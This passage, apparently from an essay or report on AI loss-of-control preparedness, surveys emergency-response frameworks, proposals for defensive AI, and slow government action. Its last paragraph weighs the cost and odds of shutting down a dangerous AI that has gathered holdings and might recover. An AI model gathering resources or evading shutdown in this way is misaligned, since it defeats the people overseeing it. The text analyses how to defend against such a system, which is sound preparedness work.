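Other preparations concern who decides, and how quickly. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, propose a framework that emphasises ready organisations and coordination among them. Participants in the exercise that Smith and colleagues describe wanted a detailed plan, secure communications, and a private channel to China before any crisis. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, calls for AI systems that actively fight malicious ones. Such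 systems would be available sooner than a hunter/killer AI that nobody had begun to build, but would raise the same question of control.

Governments may do little of this in time. Gruetzemacher reports that no state has acted on existing research on how to feed people after a global catastrophe. A participant in the *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* discussion doubted that even a first disaster would lead to massive investment in defence, because the Covid-19 pandemic had not ended risky research on viruses.

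Lowering the harm from a shutdown would let defenders act earlier, when an AI had fewer holdings and less chance of recovering. If preparation cut the cost in the earlier example from $200 billion to $50 billion, a shutdown with a 50% chance of working would be worth trying once the threat was more than 5% likely. But if defenders acted every time the chance was just above 5%, about 19 out of 20 shutdowns would be false alarms. People might start ignoring orders to disconnect, so governments would also need to get better at identifying real threats.
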